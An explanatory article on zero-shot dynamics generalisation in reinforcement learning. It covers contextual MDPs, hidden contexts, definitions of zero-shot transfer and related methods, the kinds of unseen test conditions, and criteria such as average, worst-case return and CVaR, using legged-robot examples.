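# Zero-shot adaptation in reinforcement learning: acting acceptably in unseen dynamics without fine-tuning

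## Policies, dynamics and contexts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Researchers have used it to master board and video games, make legged robots walk and control the plasma in experimental fusion reactors. The resulting programs tend to be closely fitted to the environment they trained in. Many fail when an environment that looks much the same responds differently to their actions, because the robot has become heavier, the floor is wet or a motor has lost some power. Research on zero-shot adaptation studies programs that must cope with such changes.

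### The Markov decision process

The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step the environment is in some state s. For a walking robot, the state might be the angles and speeds of the joints and the tilt and speed of the trunk. The agent picks an action a, such as a target position for every joint. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a number that measures how well that step served the task. An episode is one run of this loop, from a starting state until the task ends, the robot falls or time runs out, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the policy's expected return.

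The usual mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple:

M = (S, A, R, T, p)

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R the reward function and p the distribution of starting states. The transition function T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Without a limit on the number of steps, the sum of rewards may be infinite, so researchers either stop the episode after a fixed number of steps or multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is below 1.

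"Markov" refers to an assumption about T. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If it holds and the agent observes the whole state, a policy that uses only the current state can do as well as one that also uses the history.

The transition function T, or dynamics, describes the physics of the environment, such as masses, friction, motor strength and the delay between a command and its effect. An engineer writes the reward function, but the environment determines the dynamics, and the agent normally sees only the outcomes T produces. Because the expected return depends on both the policy and T, a policy is always best for some particular dynamics.

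### A robot under load and on oil

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg and has points for feet, so small changes in weight or grip easily upset its balance. Its policy was trained in simulation with added loads from −1 to 3 kg and friction coefficients (a measure of grip) from 0.4 to 1.2. On the real robot, the policy failed in every trial with 15 kg mounted on the torso and, in a separate test, in every trial on a plastic sheet coated with oil.

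In the simulated version of the experiment, the robot was given changing speed commands for 1,000 seconds, divided into ten-second segments. With the 15 kg load, the policy completed about 3% of the segments. It did not produce enough torque to hold the weight up, and the robot collapsed backwards soon after the start. With friction at 0.25, the policy completed about 54%, because it pushed against the ground harder than the grip allowed. The robot's body was capable of both tasks, but the policy did not suit the dynamics. After further training for each condition, a policy for the same robot completed 97% of the segments under load and 99% on the slippery floor.

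A legged robot under load often needs a different gait, so more effort in the same gait does not help. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot carries 5 kg of battery packs on its trunk. With a policy that adapts to the load, the robot lowers its trunk and keeps all four feet on the ground for longer in each stride. With a policy that does not adapt, it keeps its old gait and falls. Changed dynamics also lead the robot into postures it rarely or never reached in training, where the network's output may be close to arbitrary and errors can compound from one step to the next.

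A policy may cope with small changes in dynamics but fail under large ones. *CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) increased the base mass of a simulated four-legged robot from its normal 5.6 kg, after training with at most 3 kg of extra mass. At two and a half times the normal mass, a standard policy walked ten metres in about 1% of runs, and at three times the normal mass in none. Four of the five kinds of terrain in the test were also new to the policy, so the load was not the only difficulty, but the zero average means that the robot failed on the familiar flat ground too. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, write that even small changes in friction, payload, motor response or gravity can cut the return sharply, though they base this on many earlier studies rather than their own measurements.

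### Contexts

Reasoning about a policy under many different dynamics requires a model that contains all of them. The standard choice is the contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor introduced in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015). It consists of a set C of contexts, a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that assigns to every context c an ordinary MDP with those states and actions. For the robot, c could be a pair of numbers, the load in kilograms and the friction of the floor.

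An episode then runs as follows. The environment draws a context c from a distribution p(c) and a starting state s₀. From then on every next state comes from

T(s′ | s, a, c)

and c keeps its value until the episode ends. The return of a policy in the whole family is its expected return in each context, averaged over p(c). The contexts that the agent meets in training need not be the ones that it meets afterwards, and most of the difficulty in the field comes from that difference.

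The main example in Hallak et al. is a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. They also mention diabetes patients, whose blood sugar follows a different course depending on age and sex. They argue that using a separate transition function for each context is more compact than adding these facts to the state, which would split the larger state space into disconnected parts because no action leads from a state with one context to a state with another. *Learning What Matters* (2026) uses the same structure under the name "hidden-parameter" MDP, where the parameter is a physical quantity such as friction.

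The context c is usually assumed to stay fixed during an episode, because this makes training more stable and makes it easier to tell which action earned which reward. In practice, c can change mid-episode. In *Contextual Intelligence*, Biedenkapp describes a robot that steps off a paved path onto the grass to let a pedestrian pass. The friction changes abruptly, then stays roughly constant until the robot steps back. A battery runs down gradually, partly because of the robot's own actions. Mráz and Biedenkapp give shifting loads and motor fatigue as further examples. Yang and colleagues tested an abrupt change by doubling the mass of the simulated torso three seconds into a walk. The standard policy's average error in forward speed rose from about 0.075 to 0.125 metres per second.

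### Observed and hidden contexts

Sometimes the agent knows the context. In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017), the agent observes the context c before each episode, so its policy can take the form π(a | s, c). If there are only a few possible contexts, the agent could learn a separate policy for each, but with many contexts it has to generalise from one to another.

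A robot on an unfamiliar floor seldom has this information. It can measure its own joints accurately and still have no sensor for friction. Biedenkapp gives a small example of what an agent loses when it cannot see the context. The context and the action are each either 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. An agent that sees the context can get a reward of 1 every time. If both contexts are equally likely and the agent has no clue which one holds, every policy gets one half on average, however much the agent trains. The context acts through the reward here, but Biedenkapp points out that the dynamics can have the same effect when one action has opposite outcomes in the same state.

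A hidden context also breaks the Markov assumption, even if the agent sees the physical state perfectly. The full state of the environment is now the pair (s, c), and the agent sees only s. That makes the problem a partially observable MDP, the general model for agents that see only part of the state. In the more familiar cases the missing part is physical, such as an object behind a wall. Here it is a constant in the laws of motion. If h stands for everything that the agent has seen in the episode so far, including the current state s, its best forecast of the next state is

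P(s′ | h, a) = Σ P(c | h) · T(s′ | s, a, c), with the sum over all contexts c.

The history has come back in, through the term P(c | h).

For example, suppose a robot is walking on a floor that is equally likely to be dry or icy, and that a normal step slips 10% of the time on a dry floor and 90% of the time on ice. The chance that its first step slips is 50%. If it does slip and then recovers its previous posture and speed, the probability of ice rises to 90%, and the chance that the next normal step slips is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the first step had gone well, that chance would be 18%. The visible state is the same in both cases, but the sensible action may well differ, perhaps a short, flat step after the slip and a normal step otherwise. A history-dependent policy can tell the two cases apart because it also uses earlier observations from the episode.

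How much the agent can find out about the dynamics depends on where it goes. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, describe a grid world in which a hidden wind pushes the agent towards one wall after each move. In the open middle of the grid, the agent drifts, and its position gradually reveals the wind. Along the downwind wall, it does not drift because the wall blocks the push.

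Hallak and colleagues note that an agent inevitably loses some reward in every new episode until it has identified the context. Its total loss, compared with an agent that knows the context from the start, therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes, however much it has learned in earlier ones.

### Changes of dynamics, reward and appearance

In the general definition, the context can determine more than the dynamics. For example, *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) uses "context" for the random seed that generates a game level and for the number that identifies one house among many.

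Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses a smart thermostat to illustrate changes in reward and dynamics. The agent has learned to keep a residential building at 22 °C. If the owner now asks for 18 °C, the reward function R changes, but what the agent has learned about how the building warms and cools still holds. If someone instead installs the agent in an office building and leaves the setting at 22 °C, the goal stays the same but the dynamics T change. Ten minutes of heating now raise the temperature by a different amount, so the agent's learned behaviour will overshoot or fall short of the target.

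A change of appearance affects the observation function, which turns the underlying state into what the agent sees, but leaves R and T unchanged. For the thermostat, an example would be a new sensor that reports in Fahrenheit. Kirk and colleagues mention the Distracting Control Suite, a set of control tasks that varies object colours and camera angle while the task itself stays the same. The best action for any given underlying state also stays the same, provided that the agent can recognise the state.

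A self-driving car faces variation in reward, dynamics and observations, which Kirk et al. illustrate with the destination, the road surface and the lighting respectively. A single event can change more than one of these, as when rain blurs the camera image and makes the road slippery. The car has to be given its destination, so the agent can normally see the part of the context that sets the reward, but it is not told the friction of the next bend.

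Studies of changing dynamics usually hold the reward constant, so a drop in return comes from the changed dynamics rather than from a new goal. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) explicitly uses one reward function for all contexts, and Smirnov and colleagues also leave rewards unchanged.

### Why agents train in simulators

According to Jeen, reinforcement learning typically needs billions of interactions with the environment to solve hard problems, which would take hundreds of years to collect in the physical world. Actions early in training are also close to random, so a real robot would constantly fall over and damage itself. Training in a simulator avoids both problems. Yang and colleagues trained each of their walking policies in about four hours on a single laptop.

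In a simulator, researchers also control the context, because load and friction are numbers in a program that they can set, vary and read exactly. In the real world, these values are not easy to recover. In a simulated test, Dai and colleagues tried to infer the friction of a slippery floor from recordings of the robot's movements. They estimated a coefficient of 0.89, but the true value was 0.25. A policy trained with this estimate did not complete a single segment of the walking test.

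## What zero-shot rules out and what it allows

An agent usually trains in simulated contexts that researchers choose, and then works in a real context that they did not choose. Kirk and colleagues define this problem formally as zero-shot policy transfer. They take a contextual MDP with a set of contexts C and pick two subsets of it, the training contexts C_train and the test contexts C_test. A learning algorithm interacts with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps and episodes and produces a policy π. The policy's score is

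J(π) = E[return of π in context c], with c drawn from C_test.

The return covers a single episode. The contexts follow the distribution p(c), rescaled so that the probabilities inside C_test add up to 1.

In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the random seed that determines the level. An algorithm trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game, and its score is the average return over all the levels the generator can produce. For the two-legged robot described earlier, C_train would contain friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2, and C_test could contain 0.25.

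The definition rules out training in the test contexts and preparing the agent with data from them. For example, the robot may not practise on the slippery floor, and its engineers may not use recordings from that floor to prepare it.

### Frozen weights, changing behaviour

A zero-shot policy can change its behavior during an episode, because the definition treats a policy as a function from histories to actions. On the floor that might be dry or icy, it can shorten its step after a first slip. Its weights stay fixed, and only its memory changes. That memory may be a list of recent observations or the hidden state of a recurrent network, a vector that the network updates at every time step. Kirk and colleagues explicitly allow such adaptation, provided that it happens within the one episode that counts.

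In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) observed a network's internal outputs change while its weights stayed frozen. They trained one policy on randomly generated legged and wheeled robots, then ran it on four humanoid models with no input identifying the body it controlled. Over 4,096 runs, the average output of the network's second layer was similar for all four bodies during the first second, but by five seconds the outputs had formed distinct clusters. The policy's memory also seems to help with control. On ten robots absent from training, the policy scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal. A comparison policy that received the robot's kinematic data but had a memory of only 64 time steps scored 0.78.

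Adapting without retraining is as old as the term "zero-shot" in reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues trace the term partly to *ADAPT* (Harrison, 2017), whose full title includes the phrase "zero-shot adaptive policy transfer". ADAPT trains a policy in a simulator and adds a second controller that limits how far differences in dynamics can push the system off course during the run. On two simulated vehicle-like systems with four kinds of disturbance, it earned 50% to 300% more reward than the policy alone, with no fine-tuning.

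Later restatements can sound stricter. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), for example, describes zero-shot generalisation as working without any fine-tuning or "adaptation period". This fits the original definition if the phrase means practice before scoring begins, but not if it means that the policy is forbidden to respond to what happens in the episode.

Memory helps only if the agent can infer the context from a stretch of history shorter than the episode, as Jeen points out.

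### Neighbouring problems

*Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation* (Arndt, Hazara and colleagues, 2019) uses both fine-tuning and meta-learning in an experiment with a robot arm. The arm holds a floorball stick and has to hit a puck so that it stops at a target, but the friction is unknown. The researchers first trained an ordinary policy in a simulator with randomised friction and puck mass. They then fine-tuned it on the real robot, adjusting the policy's weights after every 16 shots to increase the reward.

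Their meta-learned policy went through the same updates on the robot, but its training had prepared it for them. In each simulated context, it made three updates of 16 shots, and the outer training loop then adjusted the starting weights to improve performance after those updates. On the real robot, the ordinary policy was better before any update. After updates, the meta-learned policy improved steadily or levelled off, while the ordinary policy sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. The researchers had to stop one run because the policy began producing unsuitable swings. There were only three runs for each of two pucks, but the simulated results followed the same pattern.

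Arndt and colleagues write that tasks that depend so heavily on the dynamics cannot transfer zero-shot. This is plausible for the puck, because the policy makes one decision per episode and gets no information about the friction until the puck is sliding. A walking robot gets new evidence about the dynamics with every step, so the conclusion does not carry over to it.

Some forms of meta-learning are zero-shot and others are not. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that spends H episodes in a new context and is scored only on the returns after the first K episodes, where K is the "shot". In the simplest version of MAML, a method that learns good starting weights, K is 1 and H is 2, so the agent uses the first episode to update its weights and is scored on the second. If K is 0 and H is 1, the agent gets only one episode and is scored on it, which is the situation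 that Kirk and colleagues define.

Domain adaptation uses target data before deployment, often together with much more data from the training environment, or source. In *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, for example, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023) assume one step of target experience for every ten from the source. They use the target data to train several models that predict the next state. For each source transition, these models predict where the same action would have led in the target, and the algorithm compares the estimated future return from the predicted states with that from the state actually reached in the source. It keeps the 25% of each batch with the closest match to train the policy. A source transition can therefore be useful even if the target's physics would have led to a different state, as long as the two states are about equally good.

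In system identification, engineers instead estimate the simulator's physical parameters from the real system's behaviour and then train a policy in the corrected simulator. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025), the robot first collects data with simple learned policies. The researchers then choose further commands so that its movements provide as much information as possible about its inertia and motors. On a four-legged robot and a humanoid, the resulting policies followed commands more accurately than policies trained with domain randomisation.

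A continual learner keeps updating its weights during deployment and retains the changes. According to the survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), this permanence separates continual learning from test-time adaptation. A system can do both. In *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026), the policy trains inside a learned model of the dynamics, and on the robot an encoder turns recent experience into an extra input for the policy. Between weight updates, such a robot adapts much like a zero-shot policy with memory.

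| Approach | Data from the test context | When | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | Only observations from the scored episode | During that episode | Hidden state or other memory | Liu and colleagues, first attempt |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | After deployment, before the scored episodes | Policy weights | Arndt and colleagues, ordinary policy |
| Domain adaptation | Yes, often little | Before deployment | Policy weights or a learned model | Xu and colleagues |
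| System identification | Yes | Before the policy trains | Simulator parameters | *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* |
| Meta-learning | Usually a few episodes | At the start of deployment | Weights or hidden state | Arndt and colleagues, meta-learned policy |
| Continual learning | Yes | Throughout deployment | Weights, permanently | *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* |

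### Borderline cases

Researchers often still call a result zero-shot when they have fitted the simulator to real recordings. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) records a legged robot moving its joints in the air, searches for simulator parameters that reproduce the recordings, trains a walking policy and deploys it "zero-shot on hardware". *DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) use the term in the same way for offline domain randomisation, which fits the range of simulated contexts to existing real data.

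This usage matches the definition in *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), where zero-shot means that a policy needs no further interaction with any environment after training. It conflicts with the definition of Kirk and colleagues, who count using samples from the test environment as one way to relax the zero-shot assumption. Arndt and Kyrki have used the term in both senses. In their 2019 puck study, they presented system identification as an option for when zero-shot transfer is impossible.

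The disagreement matters less if one asks which part of the context the data reveal. A robot that moves its legs in the air produces data about its motors and joints but not about the ground. Its policy therefore has prior information about the motors, but must still handle the friction of a new floor zero-shot.

A second difficult case is a policy that takes a short vector, or latent, as an extra input. Some methods, such as Rapid Motor Adaptation, compute the latent from recent experience while the robot acts. *Learning Fast Adaptation with Meta Strategy Optimization* (2019) instead tries different latents on the real robot and keeps the one that performs best. *T2-z* (2026) applies a similar idea to a world model, a network that predicts the outcomes of actions. It adjusts the latent until the predictions match what happened in the new environment, and one recorded trajectory is enough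 in most settings. Both methods keep the network's weights frozen.

*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) groups this kind of search with direct inference as ways to improve zero-shot performance. Li and colleagues call it few-shot, even though they change no network weights, and *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) also treats a search over a handful of episodes as a step beyond zero-shot inference. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, the search is zero-shot if the agent carries it out within the scored episode using only data from that episode, but not if it uses earlier episodes in the test context.

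A method can therefore freeze its policy weights and still not be zero-shot. *Warp* (2026) keeps the original policy fixed but trains a small added network to modify its actions for high return in the new conditions. The network initially leaves every action unchanged, so only the first run measures how well the original policy transfers zero-shot.

Whether a policy that changes its weights during deployment counts as zero-shot can depend on the definition. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* describes policies with temporary weights that gradient descent updates during deployment and the system later discards. One of them, RoboTTT, uses 8,000 time steps of history. If all of that history comes from the current episode, the whole procedure, including the weight updates, is still a function from histories to actions, so the formal definition does not exclude it, although a definition that requires frozen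 weights would.

The third case is memory that lasts for several episodes. RL², a standard meta-learning method, keeps the hidden state of its recurrent network from one episode to the next and maximises total return over all of them. Its weights stay frozen, but later episodes benefit from practice. Jeen regards this as violating the one-episode limit. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), whose agent also remembers earlier attempts, calls the result few-shot.

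Liu and colleagues report that their policy scored 0.96 on average without any practice and 0.98 after five seconds of it. The gain was larger for TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that giving up early reward for information can be worthwhile, so a policy trained to maximize its total reward over several attempts may even accept a poor first one. A zero-shot score should therefore count only the first attempt.

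Such results are easy to misread because papers use the same terms differently. In *LocoFormer* and *Human-Timescale Adaptation*, an "episode" contains several "trials", while in the meta-learning tutorial a "trial" contains several "episodes". Whether an improvement counts as zero-shot can also depend on whether a fall ends the episode. If a robot can get up and walk better within the same episode, the improvement is zero-shot, but if the fall ends the episode, the robot has had practice and the same improvement no longer counts.

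### The other meaning of "zero-shot RL"

Other papers use "zero-shot RL" to mean handling new rewards under the same dynamics. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) defines a zero-shot agent as one that first explores an environment without rewards and can then solve any task in it with no more learning or planning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes this setting as a family of MDPs that share the same states, actions, transition function and starting distribution, and differ only in their reward function.

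A common approach is to learn a vector of features φ(s) for every state and a large family of policies, each with its own vector z. The policy π_z is trained to do well when the reward is φ(s)·z. For a new task, someone supplies a set of states with their rewards, and a least-squares fit finds

z* = argmin Σ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ)·z)², with the minimum over z and the sum over the labelled states.

The agent then follows the policy for z*. Forward-backward representations, one method of this family, reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on the reward itself when the training data was good.

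Grigsby and colleagues argue that zero-shot RL is unsuitable for zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense, because the agent needs reward-labelled data before its first attempt. For rewards, this requirement is often mild, because whoever sets the task can usually calculate the reward for states in old recordings. But nobody can add the friction of an unknown floor to those recordings in the same way.

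An agent that is zero-shot in this second sense may also cope badly with new dynamics. Grigsby and colleagues trained such an agent to make a simulated humanoid imitate recorded movements, without varying wind or gravity. Its average error in joint position was 117 in its usual test and 195 under wind and gravity outside the training range. With varied wind and gravity in training, the error under the unfamiliar conditions was 152, and adding an estimate of the current dynamics reduced it to 146.

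Researchers in the second literature also disagree about what counts as zero-shot. Di Ventura and colleagues rule out fine-tuning and planning, but find that the usual ban on "substantial computation" sets no clear limit. They propose a strict standard under which the computation needed to find a policy may not grow with the number of policies the agent has stored. Many researchers accept a search through stored policies as zero-shot, but it fails this standard.

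Jeen uses "zero-shot RL" for both problems, calling them task generalisation and dynamics generalisation. From here on, "zero-shot" refers to dynamics generalisation unless otherwise noted.

### Reasons for the aim

Kirk and colleagues give safety on first use as one of the two main reasons for studying such a restrictive problem. Even a robot that will keep learning after deployment has to behave reasonably well at the start, or it would be unsafe to deploy. They therefore see zero-shot transfer and continual learning as mostly complementary.

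The second reason is that fixed weights make a policy easier to check. In high-stakes uses, people may want to verify a policy formally or examine how it reaches its decisions, and both take a lot of work. They can do this once if the weights stay fixed, but may have to repeat it after every update if the weights keep changing. The argument is strongest for memoryless policies. A history-dependent policy can act differently in the same visible state even when its weights are fixed, so auditors also have to consider what its memory might contain.

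Kirk and colleagues concede that real deployments will often allow some relaxation of the zero-shot restriction. A team may have recordings from the target environment, a description of the new context, or permission to let the agent keep learning there. The researchers still expect zero-shot methods to be useful as a base to which the team can add data and domain knowledge.

They also warn that good zero-shot performance may come with worse continual learning. The puck experiment shows a similar conflict over a few updates. The ordinary policy did better on the first shot, but the meta-learned policy was more reliable after four updates, which required 64 practice shots.

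## What counts as unseen, and what counts as acceptable

Under the definition of zero-shot transfer, researchers can choose the test contexts, and a policy's score is its average return over them. Two policies with the same score may therefore have faced very different tests, and a robot whose policy has a high score may still fall every time it walks onto ice.

### Kinds of unseen dynamics

The two-legged robot described earlier trained with added loads from −1 to 3 kg and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2. A test context can be new to it in several ways.

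The mildest kind of unseen dynamics is a new draw from the training distribution. For example, the policy has almost certainly never trained on a load of 1.37 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.72, but it has trained on thousands of similar pairs. A good result on new draws shows that the policy has not simply memorised its training contexts.

Interpolation means testing at a value between the training values. If the robot had trained only at frictions of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, a test at 0.6 would be interpolation. When training covers the whole range densely, interpolation and new draws are almost the same. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses "interpolation" for new draws from the training range.

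A test can also combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. For example, the robot might train with loads of up to 3 kg on a normal floor and with no load on slippery floors, then have to carry 3 kg over a slippery floor. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. In their example, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 during training while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies while friction stays at 1, so the policy cannot learn that the two can change together. They define the new combinations as those inside the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. But their own example, with friction and gravity both at 0.5, lies outside that hull. A safer definition of a new combination is one whose values each occurred in training, but never together.

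In extrapolation, at least one value lies outside its training range, as with the 15 kg load and the friction of 0.25 in the robot's tests. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) treats the case of one value outside its range and one inside as a separate "mixed" test. Packer and colleagues moved every value out of range at once. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they trained with torso density from 750 to 1,250 and joint friction from 0.5 to 1.1. In the "extreme" version, density was 500–750 or 1,250–1,500, and friction was 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4.

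Across six simulated tasks, policies trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded in 78% of episodes when they trained and tested in one fixed context. On new contexts drawn from the training range they succeeded in 71%, and their extrapolation score was 48%. The drop varied a lot between tasks, and for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the figures were 86%, 40% and 10%. In two of the three tests that make up the extrapolation score, the policy had trained in a single context, so part of the drop comes from the lack of variety in training.

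The last kind of change is in a quantity that stayed fixed throughout training. If the delay between command and movement was the same in every training episode, a robot with a slower motor faces new dynamics even if its load and friction are ordinary. This is extrapolation from a single value, so there is no training range against which to judge how far away the new value is, and the designers may not know that the quantity matters. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated walker in one fixed context and then changed its mass and added a constant wind. Its return fell quickly, and faster with mass than with wind. Varying other quantities can help, as they found that training with varied physics often also made policies more robust to sensor and motor noise, although the training had included no such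 noise.

Kirk and colleagues rank these tests by difficulty. Interpolating an ordered quantity, such as friction, is easiest. New combinations that involve unordered categories, such as types of terrain, are harder. Extrapolation is harder still, and hardest for a category that never occurred in training. They argue that standard methods are unlikely to extrapolate at all, because a policy never learns in training what to do with entirely new values. That is too pessimistic for small steps outside the range. The two-legged robot completed 54% of its segments at a friction of 0.25, which is below the training range by about a fifth of that range's width. It completed only 3% with the 15 kg load, which exceeded the training range by three times its width. Load and friction are not directly comparable, but "out of range" clearly covers both mild and severe cases.

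### Why success needs an assumption

No method can succeed on arbitrary new dynamics. Suppose that, on floors more slippery than any in training, a robot's first step decides the whole episode, and the step can be either long or short. In world A, the long step earns a return of 1, and the short step ends in a fall and a return of 0. In world B, the returns are swapped. The two worlds behave identically at every friction in the training range, so training produces the same policy in both. If this policy takes the long step with probability q, its expected return is q in world A and 1 − q in world B, so it gets no more than one half in at least one of them.

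More training data from the same range would not help, because the data would still be identical in both worlds. Memory would not help either, because the robot learns nothing about the floor until it takes the step. Kirk and colleagues make the same point informally and add that a method that improves generalisation in some settings may well harm it in others.

We therefore need an assumption that connects the test contexts to the training contexts. For new draws, we assume that both come from the same distribution, as is usual in image classification. For extrapolation, we need an assumption about the physics. A common one is smoothness, which means that a small change in mass or friction changes the result of an action only slightly.

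Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, worked out how much smoothness gives. If the next states in two contexts never differ by more than δ and the rewards are the same, the expected return of a fixed policy differs by at most a constant times δ. An agent can do better if it also knows how the next state s′ responds to the context. From a single training context c₀, it can then estimate the next state in a nearby context c with a straight line:

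s′(c) ≈ s′(c₀) + (∂s′/∂c) · (c − c₀)

The error in expected returns calculated this way is provably at most K · ‖c − c₀‖², where K depends on the smoothness of the dynamics and rewards, the policy and the discount factor γ. The error is very small near c₀, but the bound quadruples whenever the distance from c₀ doubles.

Both results hold only for a small discount factor γ. If an error in the state carries over undiminished to the next step, and the policy's action changes as fast as the state does, γ has to be below 0.5. A reward ten steps ahead then counts for less than a thousandth of its value, whereas researchers usually train walking robots with γ at about 0.99. Walking also lacks the smoothness that the results require, because a foot either grips or slips. The theory supports the intuition that small changes are less dangerous than large ones, but it guarantees nothing for a legged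 robot.

The problem can be hard even when the environments are similar. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) considered a family of environments with nearly the same transition probabilities and rewards. Each environment was easy to solve on its own, and one policy was close to optimal in all of them from the starting state. They proved that, in the worst case, an algorithm still cannot find a policy with a good average return over the family from an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the episode length and the state dimension. This holds even when the new environments are drawn from the same distribution as the training environments.

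The problem becomes tractable if the shared policy is close to optimal from every state, not just the starting state. However, Malik and colleagues' algorithm for this case requires the environments to have identical, deterministic transitions, so it can handle new rewards but not new dynamics.

### Three policies on three floors

Even with a fixed set of test contexts, there are several ways to decide whether a policy is good enough. For example, a delivery robot might work on three kinds of floor. The table gives the probability of each floor, the best return any policy could get there, and the returns of three policies.

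| Floor | Probability | Best attainable | Fast | Cautious | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.2 | 65 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Concrete | 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Carpet | 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 80 |

The fast policy is perfect on concrete and carpet but falls on ice. The cautious policy walks slowly but safely everywhere, and the middle policy is a compromise. The main criteria below use J(π, c), the expected return of policy π in context c, and J*(c), the best attainable return in that context.

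| Criterion | Definition | Fast | Cautious | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | Mean of J(π, c), weighted by probability | 80 | 60 | 74 |
| Worst-case return | Lowest J(π, c) in any context | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| CVaR at 20% | Mean of J(π, c) over the worst 20% of contexts | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| CVaR at 40% | Mean of J(π, c) over the worst 40% of contexts | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Maximum regret (lower is better) | Largest J*(c) − J(π, c) in any context | 65 | 40 | 20 |
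| Pass rate at 50 | Probability that J(π, c) is at least 50 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average return over the worst contexts, taken from the lowest return upward until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction. For the middle policy, the worst 40% consists of the ice, with probability 0.2, and another 0.2 from the other floors, so its CVaR is (0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 80) / 0.4 = 65.

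The fast policy has the best average return, the cautious policy has the best worst case, and the middle policy has the smallest maximum regret. CVaR is highest for the cautious policy at the 20% level and for the middle policy at the 40% level. Each policy is therefore the best by some reasonable standard, and the returns alone don't determine which standard is right. The designer has to decide what counts as acceptable, based on how bad a failure would be.

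The conflict arises because each of these policies makes a fixed compromise between the floors. A policy that identified the floor almost immediately and adjusted its gait could get close to 65 on ice and 100 elsewhere. It would then roughly match or beat the other three on every criterion in the table.

### Arguments for each criterion

The average suits a robot that makes many trips and whose failures do little harm. If a fall only spills a parcel, the total over a year matters most, and the fast policy has the highest total. The average is simple to estimate, but it depends on probabilities that the designer may not know. If ice made up between about 29% and 67% of the floors, with the rest split evenly between the other two kinds, the middle policy would have the best average, and with even more ice the cautious policy would.

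A good average can also hide disastrous failures. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that, on average, an autonomous car does not crash. Some common statistics hide more than the average does. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* uses the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores to reduce the influence of outliers. If scores were sampled from the three floors in proportion to their probabilities, the interquartile mean would give the fast policy a perfect 100, because all of its falls would be in the discarded lowest quarter.

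The worst-case criterion requires no probabilities, only a list of the contexts that could occur. It is the natural choice when even one failure would be intolerable, but it sacrifices performance in the other contexts. The cautious policy scores 40 points lower on four floors out of five and 60 points higher on the fifth. Majumdar and Pavone's counterexample is a car that would never leave the garage because its only goal is never to crash.

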